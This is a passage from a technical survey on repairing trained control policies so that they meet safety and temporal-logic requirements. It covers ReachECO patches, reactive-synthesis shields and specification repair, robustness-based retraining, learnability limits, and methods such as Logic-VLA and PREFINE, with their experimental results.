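| Reward after repair | 3.066 | 2.994 | 3.060 |
| Minutes for proof and repair | 15 | 23 | 65 |

This suggests that choosing a policy with cells from the start can make a difficult proof much easier. It doesn't solve the competition task, because the competition supplies an ordinary network and Kresse and colleagues trained their own policies.

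Policy 2 passed the proof without any repair, yet it broke the speed limit in 4.4 per cent of runs from the 130-metre circle. The failing runs began outside the certified region, so they did not trigger a repair by ReachECO. An operator relying on the certificate would have to ensure that every approach begins inside that region.

Repairing policy 3 changed less than 0.001 per cent of its roughly 689 million cells but nearly doubled the size of its circuit, which originally had about 6,900 lookup tables. Changing so few cells can also have a large effect on behaviour, since almost a quarter of this policy's runs from the start region had been unsafe before the repair.

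The naive patch corrects every safe cell from which the policy could enter an unsafe state in one step, whether or not the spacecraft can reach that cell from the start region. It would add an estimated 13 to 17 times as many lookup tables as the policy itself contains. Part of the difference from ReachECO arises because the naive patch is meant to protect start states that ReachECO ignores. But checking one step ahead isn't always enough, and ReachECO had to check two steps ahead in 21 cases.

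### The car that had passed every test

In the driving task Car2D, the car has to pass two obstacles on its way to a goal. The original policy passed every test run but failed the proof. ReachECO repaired it in 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells. It ran 1,358 searches one step ahead, 88 two steps ahead and 7 three steps ahead. The patch added 76 lookup tables, about 4 per cent of the original circuit.

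The repaired policy is certified for at least 100 one-second steps, or until the car reaches the goal. The start region is a square metre with a narrow range of headings and speeds.

The test runs almost never entered some of the repaired cells, and the original actions there may already have been safe. The repair could still be worthwhile if the engineer needs a proof. Kresse and colleagues plot runs from before and after the repair but report no reward for this task, so it is unclear whether the repair made the car drive worse.

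### Where the method applies

The proof depends on equations that describe the system exactly or with a known margin of error. In the cruise-control task, the other car drives at a constant speed, so the proof no longer applies if it brakes. The analysis also assumes that the policy receives the exact state. With a noisy sensor, the policy could choose the action assigned to a neighbouring cell and miss a correction it needs.

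The experiments involve only two to four state variables. Each docking variable has 162 intervals, so adding two more such variables would multiply the number of cells by about 26,000. ReachECO analyses only the cells the system can reach, but their number can also grow quickly. Kresse and Lampert trained a policy of the same type to control a simulated humanoid, but nobody has shown that ReachECO could certify such a policy. The competition's verifiers have similar limits, with policies of at most 12 inputs and fewer than 1,000 neurons.

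Someone who already has an ordinary neural network can't apply the circuit patch directly. They would first have to train a policy with cells, either from scratch or by imitating the network, and that policy might perform worse, as it did on HalfCheetah. Training a new policy removes much of the advantage of repairing a policy instead of replacing it. The method is more useful to engineers who expect to need a proof and can choose the type of policy in advance.

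ReachECO also handles only rules about avoiding unsafe states, with or without a goal that ends the run. Its certificate doesn't always show that the system reaches the goal, since a policy that hovers safely until the step limit also passes. An engineer could express a deadline or a task order by adding a clock or a memory flag to the state, but this would enlarge the state space further. The procedure can't enforce a liveness requirement such as "keep returning to the charging station".

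## Reactive synthesis around a trained policy

Unlike ReachECO, reactive synthesis can enforce liveness requirements as well as safety. It constructs a strategy that satisfies a temporal-logic formula under every environment behavior that meets stated assumptions. Engineers can put this strategy around a trained policy as a shield. If the assumptions turn out to be false, engineers can repair the specification and the shield without changing the policy's network.

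### Synthesis as a game

The synthesis algorithm treats the specification as the rules of a game between the system and its environment. In each turn, the environment sets the input variables, then the system sets the output variables. The system wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the formula. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs.

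A standard example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The inputs are whether the water is high and whether there is methane in the air, and the output is whether the pump runs. The pump has to run when the water is high, but it must stay off when there is methane, because it could set off an explosion. With ○ for "at the next step", the two guarantees are

□(high water → ○pump)

□(methane → ○¬pump).

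These requirements are unrealizable on their own because the environment can produce high water and methane together, and the pump can't be both on and off. The designers therefore add an assumption, □¬(high water ∧ methane), which rules out this combination. The system can then win by running the pump only when the water is high.

Synthesis for full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. A bound of the form 2^(2ⁿ) already has 309 digits at n = 10. Many researchers therefore use a fragment called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the form

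(start_e ∧ □step_e ∧ □◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇A_m) → (start_s ∧ □step_s ∧ □◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇G_n).

A GR(1) specification is an implication, with assumptions about the environment on the left side and guarantees of the system on the right. Each side has a condition on the initial state, a rule that every step must satisfy, and a list of conditions that must hold infinitely often. Solving a GR(1) game takes time polynomial in the number of game states.

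That number can still be large because it doubles with every Boolean variable. The submarine game discussed below has 25 variables, which gives about 34 million combinations of values. Solvers avoid listing every state by using formulas to describe sets of states.

Some requirements also need rewording to fit GR(1). For example, "high water is always eventually cleared" becomes □◇¬flag, where flag is an extra variable that is true when the water has risen and has not yet been cleared.

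### Shields that leave the policy free to choose

An ordinary winning strategy gives one response in each situation, which would leave a trained policy nothing to decide. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) instead compute a permissive strategy, which gives a set of allowed actions and wins whichever the system picks. A maximally permissive strategy contains every winning strategy. In the mine, it would force the pump on after high water and off after methane, and allow either choice the rest of the time. A policy could then run the pump early if, say, electricity is cheap.

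Wen and colleagues train a policy within these limits. The same set of actions can also serve as a shield for an existing policy.

For safety properties, a maximally permissive strategy always exists. Liveness properties are harder, as Wen and colleagues show with a two-state game. The system earns 10 points for each turn it spends in the first state, but it must eventually move to the second, where it earns nothing. It may wait any finite number of turns, so every winning strategy can be improved by waiting one turn longer. No finite-memory strategy can allow every finite delay while forbidding an infinite one.

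A deadline avoids this problem because it turns the requirement into a safety property. Wen and colleagues tried this on a 3-by-3 grid with two robots. The controlled robot had to avoid the other one and keep returning to either of two corners, with a counter limiting the number of moves between visits. It earned 1 point whenever the two robots stood diagonally to each other, with a discount factor of 0.9, so it could earn a discounted total of at most 10.

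| Limit on the counter | Learned reward | Learning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No counter, memoryless permissive strategy | 5.74 | 10 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 |

A looser deadline gave the robot more freedom and more reward, but it enlarged the game and slowed learning. Synthesis time also rose steeply with grid size, from 0.1 seconds on a 3-by-3 grid to 300 seconds on a 10-by-10 grid, even with collision avoidance as the only rule.

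*Follow the STARs* (2025) presents a shield for already trained policies that handles liveness as well as safety. The method precomputes a template that represents infinitely many winning strategies and marks where the system has to make progress. The shield uses the run's history to determine when to push the policy towards its goal, and an operator can adjust how strongly it interferes at runtime. It needs access only to the policy's proposed actions, but it also needs a known transition graph of the environment.

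### When an assumption fails

A shield's guarantee is an implication, so if the environment breaks an assumption, the formula is true whatever the system does, but in practice the shield provides no useful guidance. For example, if high water and methane do occur together, the pump's shield has no allowed action left.

In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues repair the specification at this point. They use inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that finds logical rules to fit given examples. In the mine, the repair goes as follows:

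1. A monitor detects high water and methane in the same step, which violates the assumption.
2. The learner weakens the assumption so that it allows the observed run.
3. A solver checks whether the new specification is realizable. It isn't, because the pump would have to be both on and off. The solver produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation.
4. The learner weakens the first guarantee to □((high water ∧ ¬methane) → ○pump).
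5. The solver confirms that this version is realizable and computes a new shield from it.

The designers also wanted high water to always be cleared eventually. The realizability check showed that this was impossible if methane could stay forever, because the pump could then never run. They therefore assumed that the air is infinitely often free of methane for two steps in a row, which is how long the pump needs to bring the water down. A hand-written shield might have relied on this assumption without anyone noticing.

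However, this is a liveness assumption, so the monitor can never establish that it has failed. Georgescu and colleagues therefore suggest that the system warn its engineers in such cases rather than start a repair.

Their shield also doesn't force the policy to make progress. It blocks any action after which the system could no longer guarantee reaching its goals, but it lets the policy postpone those goals indefinitely.

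### What the repair procedure guarantees

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable, that the observed run satisfies its assumptions, and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stronger than the original ones. But a specification with no guarantees would also have these properties, so they don't limit how much the repair weakens the guarantees. That depends on how the learner searches.

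They also conclude that the system's current state lies within the new winning region, the set of states from which the system can still win. This doesn't follow from the four properties. A winning strategy may exist from the start of the run, but the system may have already left the winning region while relying on the old assumptions.

In the second test environment, the Atari game Seaquest, the player can face the same problem as the car that is already too close to the wall to brake. The player steers a submarine that rescues divers and has to surface for air. In the specification, the submarine moves 4 units of depth per step and uses 1 unit of oxygen per step under water. At depth 92 it needs 23 steps, and therefore 23 units of oxygen, to surface, so a shield built on this assumption would allow it to be there with 30 units left. If the oxygen then starts to run out twice as fast, the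 submarine needs 46 units, and no new shield can get it to the surface in time.

### Results in the mine

Georgescu and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN) for 200,000 steps in a simulated mine where the assumption held, then tested it where the assumption failed. They also tested two symbolic controllers, which follow a fixed synthesised strategy instead of learning one, and two methods that build constraints into training, CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. A run counts as a success if it satisfies the repaired guarantees.

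| Version | Training reward | Training success (%) | Test reward | Test success (%) | Test actions overridden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic controller, original specification | −850 | 100 | −821 | 0 | – |
| Symbolic controller, repaired specification | −828 | 100 | −1,018 | 100 | – |
| DQN without a shield | −883 | 0 | −672 | 0 | – |
| DQN with a fixed shield | −807 | 100 | −747 | 0 | 40 |
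| DQN with the adaptive shield | −807 | 100 | −765 | 100 | 19 |
| CPO | −845 | 100 | −780 | 1 | – |
| Lagrangian PPO | −755 | 100 | −691 | 1 | – |

After the assumption failed, only the DQN with the adaptive shield and the symbolic controller obeyed the rules, and the DQN earned about 250 points more. The unshielded DQN earned another 93 points by breaking the rules. When no action was allowed, the fixed shield let the policy's own action through, and the policy ran the pump despite the methane. Two other shields, each enforcing only one guarantee, also failed.

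The method repairs the specification and the shield, but the last column shows that the policy itself still had faults. The adaptive shield replaced almost one action in five, so the trained network would break the rules if it controlled the pump without the shield.

The policies trained with CPO and Lagrangian PPO had learned to obey the rules, but this didn't generalize to a situation that never occurred in training. They had no way to detect the change.

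### Results in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the policy learned from screen images for 10 million steps. During the test, oxygen ran out twice as fast once it reached a certain level. Success meant that the submarine never ran out of oxygen. The experiment did not include a purely symbolic controller.

| Version | Training reward | Training success (%) | Test reward | Test success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
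| PPO without a shield | 142 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with a hand-written shield | 377 | 100 | 0.2 | 1 |
| PPO with a shield from the original specification | 224 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with a shield from the repaired specification | 262 | 100 | 76 | 100 |
| PPO with the adaptive shield | 225 | 100 | 59 | 100 |
| CPO | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 20 | 100 | 22 | 100 |

The adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every test run, so no repair came too late. It performed almost as well as a shield built in advance from the correct specification.

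The abstract calls the reward with the adaptive shield near-optimal, which fits the mine better than Seaquest, where the submarine lost about three quarters of its training reward. Repairing the shield during the run probably didn't cause most of this loss, because the policy lost almost as much when the shield was repaired in advance. Georgescu and colleagues note that points are harder to earn when oxygen runs out faster, and that the policy may have memorised a route, since the game is deterministic. They accept that the policy may need retraining to perform well again.

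CPO and Lagrangian PPO also scored 100 per cent on the success measure, which excludes diver rescues, but their very cautious policies earned hardly any points.

### When weakening a goal counts as repair

A method that may change the specification can always succeed by weakening it. The change to the pump's first guarantee is easy to defend, though, because no policy could have satisfied both guarantees when high water and methane occurred together. As long as the two never coincide, as in normal operation, the new guarantee requires exactly what the old one did.

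But the learner could have weakened the second guarantee instead, to □((methane ∧ ¬high water) → ○¬pump). This formula would be just as short and have the same four properties, but the pump would run in methane whenever the water was high. The original formulas don't specify that an explosion is worse than a flood. An engineer has to specify this, or at least check the repair before the pump uses it. Checking is easy because the repair consists of a few changed formulas that a person can read.

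The Seaquest repair gives up more. The original specification requires the submarine to keep rescuing divers at four depths, and the repair drops two of these goals. If the faster depletion applied to a whole dive, a return trip would use about 90 units of oxygen for the deepest divers and 66, 42 and 22 for the others. The submarine carries 64, so two of the trips would be impossible. The new assumption allows faster depletion but doesn't require it, and the shield has to prepare for the worst case. It therefore gives up the guarantee for divers at those two depths even on dives when the oxygen lasts as long as it used to.

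It therefore seems fair to call a weaker goal a repair if no strategy could have met the original goal and the new one gives up no more than necessary; otherwise, the change only lowers the standard. No longer covering the divers at the two abandoned depths is a real loss, and an engineer should report it alongside the success rate.

A specification can also need repair because it is too weak. In an example in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024), a robot arm has to reach a green region and avoid a red one, ◇green ∧ □¬red. The designer then wants it to visit a blue region too. The method learns ◇green ∧ □¬red ∧ ◇blue from examples, keeping as much of the old formula as it can. A policy that satisfied the old formula may violate the new one and so need repair. Weakening a formula doesn't create this problem, because every run that satisfied the old formula still satisfies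 the new one.

A small change to a formula's text can change its meaning a lot. Replacing □ with ◇ in "always avoid red" changes one symbol, but the new formula lets the arm enter the red region any number of times, as long as it is outside the region at least once.

### Changing the strategy itself

Engineers can also change the strategy itself instead of adding a shield. In *Explainable Reactive Synthesis*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) do this for finite transition systems, which are machines with a list of states, an output for each state, and a next state for every input. They look for the smallest number of changes that makes the machine satisfy an LTL formula, where each change gives a state a new output or a transition a new destination.

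The main example is an arbiter that shares one resource between two clients. The original version grants access to each client in turn, whether or not either has requested it. A new requirement forbids grants without a request. The repair changes the first state's output to grant nothing and redirects five transitions. One keeps the arbiter in the first state while neither client requests access, and the other four lead to two new states that make sure client 0 still gets its turn. For each change, the method also produces a run that violates the specification if that change is left out, which shows the engineer why it is needed.

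Baumeister and colleagues find the repair with bounded synthesis, which fixes the number of states in advance. A solver for Boolean formulas then looks for a correct machine of that size that differs from the original by at most k changes, and a binary search finds the smallest k that works. For a fixed k, the running time is polynomial in the number of states, but it grows quickly. With 100 states, there are roughly 10¹² ways to choose three new destinations.

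They solved 20 of 27 test cases within a limit of two hours each. These are some of the larger ones:

| Change to the specification | States | Changes | Building a new machine (seconds) | Repair and explanation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter, from 4 to 6 clients | 6 | 3 | 34 | 139 |
| Arbiter without unrequested grants, from 2 to 3 clients | 8 | 19 | 26 | 288 |
| Bus encoder, from 4 to 6 clients | 6 | 22 | 6 | 973 |
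| Artificial scaling test | 12 | 4 | 34 | 167 |

Repair took longer than building a new machine in every solved case, and no machine had more than 12 states. Repair's advantage is that the result resembles a machine the engineer already knows. As with ReachECO's patches, though, a small change can affect many runs.

### From network to program and back

A neural network has no list of states and transitions to edit, so *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis* (Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh, 2018) proposes repairing a program instead. Its method, MORL, extracts a readable program from the network, repairs it, trains a network to imitate the repaired program, and improves that network by reinforcement learning. The cycle can repeat until the policy meets its requirements.

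They tried it on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The program was a decision tree, which they repaired by hand, for instance by making the cart move in the direction the pole leans. They used no temporal-logic specification.

| Version | Reward of the program | Reward of the network that imitates it | After brief further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 11 | 39 |
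| First repair | 104 | 66 | 79 |
| Second repair | 200 | 185 | 177 |

Training took about ten times as long to become near-optimal when it started from the poor original instead of a repaired program. But this route is risky for a safety rule. In the table, the second program kept the pole up for the full 200 steps, and the network that imitated it didn't. A proof that the program obeys a rule would not apply to the network, and the further training could move the network even further from the program. Bhupatiraju and colleagues note that a user can stop before the last step. Deploying the program itself would be safer still, if it performs well enough.

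No study seems to have taken a trained neural policy and synthesised a minimally changed version that satisfies a given LTL formula. Kresse and colleagues describe strategy repair as a recent topic even for games with finitely many states. Yu and colleagues come fairly close by retraining a neural policy to reach a goal and avoid danger, but they start from a certificate function rather than an LTL formula. A combined method could extract a finite machine from the network, repair it as Baumeister and colleagues do, and train the network to imitate the result. The machine would have to be small, and the network would imitate it imperfectly.

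### What the abstraction leaves out

All the guarantees in this section apply to a simplified model. Someone has to write a labelling function that translates each real observation into the model's true-or-false variables, and the shield can only be as reliable as this translation. If a sensor reports high water correctly in 99.9 per cent of steps and its errors are independent, about 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs contain at least one error.

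The model may also omit dangers. The Seaquest specification covers depth, oxygen and divers but not enemies, so an enemy can still destroy a submarine that satisfies it. Georgescu and colleagues keep the game small enough to solve by leaving such details to the policy. They also treat random events as an opponent's moves, so the shield may forbid an action because of an event that almost never happens.

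Continuous quantities are also difficult to handle, because GR(1) needs finitely many states. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) build shields for formulas with numerical comparisons. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x and the policy chooses a whole number y. If x is below 10, y must be above 9 at the next step. If x is at least 10, y may not exceed x at the same step. When x is 5 and then 10, the only permitted y at the second step is 10, so the shield replaces a proposed 11 with 10.

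To synthesise this shield, the method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable. Treating these variables as independent would allow impossible combinations, such as y > 9 and y ≤ x when x is 5, so the method adds a formula that lists the combinations available for each kind of input. The new specification is realizable exactly when the original is. At run time, a solver turns the chosen combination back into a number.

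Their simpler design sometimes overrides a harmless action because the action satisfies a different combination of comparisons from the one the shield's internal strategy chose. A second design interferes less because it accepts any combination that keeps the system in the winning region. But the environment in these games can choose any number at each step, so if a car's speed limits where it can be a moment later, the engineer has to write that into the specification as an assumption. Physical motion is hard to capture in a few comparisons.

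Georgescu and colleagues also name continuous dynamics as a limitation of their method, and suggest signal temporal logic as a possible way to handle them. They add that the loop between learner and solver can become slow for large specifications or frequent repairs. This delay matters more in a mine, where water keeps rising while the solver looks for a new shield, than in a video game that can be paused.

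## Retraining large robot policies on temporal-logic requirements

The simplest repair is to compute a reward from the specification and train the existing policy further with it. This requires only a simulator, whereas ReachECO and the shields of the last section need a model of the environment. It also works on networks with billions of weights, which are far too large for ISAR or current verifiers.

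### Robustness as a reward

Li and colleagues used robustness as a reward in 2016, though they trained policies from scratch. The robot received nothing during a run and the robustness of the whole trajectory at the end. In their main experiment, a Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster:

□¬(table ∨ toaster) ∧ ◇slot ∧ (closed U slot) ∧ □(slot → ○□open)

The arm must never hit the table or the toaster, and it must reach the slot. It must keep its gripper closed until it reaches the slot and open from the next step on. Training took 800 runs of about 6 seconds each, or 80 minutes of movement. The policy then succeeded in all ten trials. A policy trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper.

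The value of an "and" formula is the smallest of its parts' values, so the reward depends only on the part that the robot currently satisfies worst, and training concentrates on that part. The parts need similar scales here too, so Li and colleagues manually rescaled the gripper's position, which ran from 0 to 100.

### Trading the task against the rule

A repair also has to preserve the original task, so the obvious objective is a weighted sum:

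task reward + λ · robustness.

Suppose a drone must pass a table at a distance of at least 1 metre, and it loses d² points of task reward by passing at distance d because the route is longer. Robustness is d − 1, so with a weight of λ on robustness, the drone maximises −d² + λ(d − 1) by passing at distance λ/2. With λ = 1 it passes at half a metre and breaks the rule. With λ = 4 it passes at 2 metres and loses four times as much task reward as it would at 1 metre. Only λ = 2 makes it pass at exactly 1 metre, and in a real task nobody knows the right value of λ in advance.

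Averaging robustness over runs can also favor a policy that breaks the rule more often. A policy with a robustness of 3 in half its runs and −1, a violation, in the other half averages 1, so it ranks above a policy that always scores 0.5.

Capping robustness at zero, so that extra margin adds no reward, helps with both problems. The drone then keeps exactly 1 metre away whenever λ is at least 2, and the unreliable policy averages −0.5, compared with 0 for the reliable one. But if λ is too small, breaking the rule still gives a higher total reward.

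### What a finite number of runs can't settle

Discounting makes matters worse for rules without a deadline. Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it, while a longer route always arrives after 100 steps. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the shortcut is worth 0.89 and the longer route only 0.37. A discount factor of 0.9999 would reverse the order, but a long enough route would reverse it again. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for some environments, no discounted reward chosen without knowing the transition probabilities can guarantee that the policy with the highest expected return is also the one most likely to reach the goal.

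Alur and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm, whatever reward it uses, can give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for all safety properties. Under such a guarantee, the policy is close to the best possible with high probability after a known number of samples. That number may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

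In an example adapted from their proof, a robot stands on ledge A and can move to ledge B, but not back. It must never fall. One ledge is solid, and the other gives way with probability δ at each step. A robot that stays on the solid ledge is certain to satisfy the rule, while one that stays on the weak ledge eventually falls with probability 1, however small δ is.

If δ is one in a million, 10,000 test steps have about a 99 per cent chance of passing without a fall. Without a fall, the learner has no evidence about which ledge is weak. More steps would help, but for any number of steps there is a δ small enough that a fall remains very unlikely.

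A time limit removes the difficulty. If the robot only has to stay up for 1,000 steps, the weak ledge fails with a probability of about 0.1 per cent, so a wrong guess hardly matters. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable with a PAC guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. "Always avoid" and "eventually reach" don't meet this condition, but adding a time limit to either one makes it do so.

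Knowing the smallest possible transition probability also helps. If it is at least one in a thousand, a robot would almost certainly fall within 5,000 steps on a weak ledge. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm that starts with a guess at the smallest probability, halves it at each stage and collects enough runs for that guess. With probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage on. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so an engineer can't tell when to stop.

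Le and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that learning in the limit is possible for all of LTL. They average rewards over time instead of discounting them and give the reward function a small memory.

These limits apply to learning from runs alone, not to methods such as ReachECO that use the equations of motion. Alur and colleagues add that existing algorithms often work well in practice, perhaps because real environments have structure that the worst cases lack.

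### A robot policy that takes a formula as input

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. An instruction such as "circle the table" doesn't specify how close the robot may come or when it must be back. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, therefore add an STL formula as a third input, which the operator supplies when the robot is deployed. (This is a different Wang from MORTAR's.)

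They aim to train an existing model further so that, given observations o, an instruction l and a formula φ, its actions π(o, l, φ) both complete the instruction and satisfy the formula. A single set of weights has to work for many formulas, including new ones. They assume that the instruction and the formula never conflict.

Wang and colleagues started from π0.5, a model with 2 billion weights for images and language and 300 million for actions. They first trained it on 3,000 simulated drone flights in ten warehouses. The flights covered six tasks, in which the drone had to reach target regions in a given order. This base policy doesn't receive a temporal-logic formula.

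Further training required examples of flights that satisfy a formula and flights that violate it. Wang and colleagues found these among the recorded flights using an offline monitor, a program that computes the robustness of a finished trajectory. They generated random formulas and ran the monitor on every flight, so the same flight could be a good example for one formula and a bad one for another. They kept only clear cases. Where possible, they paired each satisfying flight with violating ones that had the same instruction, the same warehouse and a similar start. This produced 8,886 satisfying examples and 13,494 pairs, covering 1,224 formulas.

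A graph represents the formula, with a node for each operator and threshold. A small network converts the graph into tokens, the units in which the model also processes words and images. These tokens come after the images and the instruction in the model's input. Wang and colleagues first trained this network to help predict the robustness of recorded flights, so that its output would reflect what a formula means as well as how it is written.

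### Keeping the drone on its task

The further training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate the satisfying flights, with the formula as an extra input. It then learns to prefer the satisfying flight in each pair.

Let L be the error with which a policy reproduces the actions of a flight. L_old is the error of a frozen copy made after the first stage, and L_new is the error of the policy in training. For each pair, define

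gain(flight) = L_old(flight) − L_new(flight)

margin = β · (gain(good flight) − gain(bad flight)).

Training minimises

H(margin − c) + w · max(L_new(good flight) − L_old(good flight), 0),

where c is a fixed target, β and w are weights, and H grows as its argument moves away from zero.

The second term, called the anchor, prevents the new policy from raising the margin while getting worse at flying the good route. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.50 on both flights, and the new policy has 0.60 on the good flight and 0.90 on the bad one. The margin has risen to 0.30β, but the error on the good flight has also risen by 0.10, so the anchor adds a penalty of 0.10w.

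Several other features of the design also help preserve task performance. Both flights in a pair are recordings of the same task, so learning to prefer one shouldn't teach the drone to abandon that task. The target c is finite, so the policy gains nothing by exceeding it, whereas a robustness reward keeps increasing with the margin. Wang and colleagues also train only small added matrices in most of the network. They didn't test the model without the anchor, so how much the anchor contributes is unknown.

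### Results on old and new formulas

The formulas in the tests combine "always", "eventually", "and" and "or" with limits on the drone's coordinates. One such formula might be

□[0,10](z ≥ 1.5) ∧ ◇[5,20](x ≤ 3),

which keeps the drone at least 1.5 metres up for the first ten seconds and sends it to one side of the warehouse between seconds 5 and 20. The tests don't include formulas about speed or distance from objects.

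Wang and colleagues compared Logic-VLA with the base policy, with its own first stage alone, and with a version that adds a robustness reward to the imitation objective. Each cell gives the percentage of flights that satisfied the formula, then the percentage that completed the task.

| Policy | Formulas from training | New thresholds and time limits | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no formula | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
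| Imitation only | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
| Imitation plus robustness | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| The same, robustness weight doubled | 78.8 / 45.0 | 72.1 / 47.4 | 81.8 / 42.0 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

Logic-VLA satisfied the most formulas in every column, and its task success fell by at most 1.8 points. With the robustness reward, doubling the weight raised satisfaction on the training formulas by 2.6 points but lowered task success by 23.5 points.

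This is the trade-off from the table example. Doubling the weight raised average robustness from 1.62 to 2.33, whereas Logic-VLA averaged 0.81 but broke fewer formulas. Its worst flight had a robustness of −1.62, compared with −5.79 for the doubled weight. The robustness reward mostly added margin beyond what the formulas required. However, Wang and colleagues tried only two weights and didn't cap the reward, so a better-designed weighted sum might do less damage.

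Logic-VLA gained about 25 points over the base policy on either kind of new formula, compared with 41 on the training formulas. Its score of 82.0 on new structures was similar to its score on the training formulas, but the new structures were easier, as the base policy satisfied 56.8 per cent of them without seeing them. They also came from only three templates.

The paper's stated goal is flights that meet both requirements, but it reports the rate for each requirement separately. Rates of 82.0 and 89.0 per cent mean that between 71 and 82 per cent of flights met both. For the base policy, the range is 32 to 41 per cent.

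Wang and colleagues also used the same two-stage training on a version with the formula written into the instruction as text. This version satisfied 66.5 per cent of the training formulas and 70.1 per cent of those with new thresholds and time limits. On the formulas with new thresholds and time limits, its improvement was about four fifths of Logic-VLA's, which suggests that the training pairs matter more there than the special encoder.

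### A new requirement is not a known violation

The base policy was not given the formulas and met about half of them by chance, so it wasn't defective in the way the earlier policies were. Logic-VLA makes the policy adjustable rather than repairing it to obey one particular rule.

An engineer who already knows the rule can test or verify the repaired policy before deployment. If the rule is given only at deployment, there may be no time for that, and the operator has only the policy's average satisfaction rate on other formulas. An average of 74.8 per cent could include formulas that the drone always satisfies and others that it never does. The study's results on formulas from training are the closest to a test of repair, and even there 18 per cent of flights broke the rule.

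In exchange, the operator can change the requirement without retraining. But if the new formula conflicts with the instruction, the model has no equivalent of the realizability check in reactive synthesis to report the conflict. It will fly a route that fails to satisfy the formula, the instruction, or both.

### A loss computed from an automaton

*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) also builds the specification into training. LTLf is LTL for finite runs, in which "eventually" means "before the run ends". The policies are autoregressive, meaning they generate a trajectory piece by piece, as a language model generates text.

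Any LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and accepts it if the formula holds. Ansarifard and colleagues use a version of this automaton that tracks probabilities, so they can estimate the probability P that a generated run satisfies the formula and compute its gradient. Training minimises

α · (−log P) + (1 − α) · (imitation loss).

The logic term reaches zero when P is 1, so unlike robustness, it doesn't reward extra margin. But the engineer still has to choose α, and the results depend heavily on it.

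In a small grid world, the agent had to avoid bombs and reach a goal. The ordinary Decision Transformer always hit a bomb, and so did versions with α up to 0.4. At 0.6 the agent avoided the bombs but never reached the goal, and at 0.8 it avoided the bombs and reached the goal every time. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less. It reached the goal safely in 4.7 per cent of runs, up from 1.8 per cent, and still hit a bomb in 65 per cent.

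This is training from recorded data rather than repair, and the original policies had almost no good behaviour to preserve. An engineer could presumably use the same loss to fine-tune a policy that already performs better, but the study doesn't test this.

### What PREFINE means by "maintained"

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts from a capable policy. Its method resembles Logic-VLA's second stage but doesn't use temporal logic. It divides recorded runs into safe and unsafe ones by their total cost, which is the sum of the values the environment assigns to unsafe behaviour. The policy learns from 100 safe and 20 unsafe runs to prefer the actions in the safe ones. An imitation term keeps the policy close to safe runs with high reward, and the reward collapsed without it.

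PREFINE's comparisons are cruder than Logic-VLA's. PREFINE compares each recorded action with one that the current policy proposes in the same state. It assumes that the proposed action is less safe than the recorded one if the recorded run was safe, and safer if the run was unsafe. This assumption is often wrong. Logic-VLA's monitor, by contrast, checks both flights in a pair.

The abstract reports over 60 per cent fewer constraint violations "while maintaining original reward behavior". The formal goal is stricter still, since it requires the same expected reward as before. These are some of the results, on scales where a cost below 1 counts as safe:

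| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| CarRun | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.93 | 0.66 | 8.24 | 0.33 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 0.87 | 0.65 | 5.65 | 0.36 |

The results support the claim about safety. Cost fell by at least 73 per cent in every task and stayed above the limit only in CarCircle. But reward stayed the same only in AntVelocity and fell in the other eleven tasks. On average, the policies lost about a quarter of their reward.

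Some of this loss may be unavoidable. In the velocity tasks, for example, the robot earns reward by running fast and incurs cost by exceeding a speed limit, so a policy that obeys the limit has to earn less. The results support the claim that PREFINE usually kept more reward than the other safe methods Verma and colleagues tested, which is weaker than the claim that it maintains the original reward.

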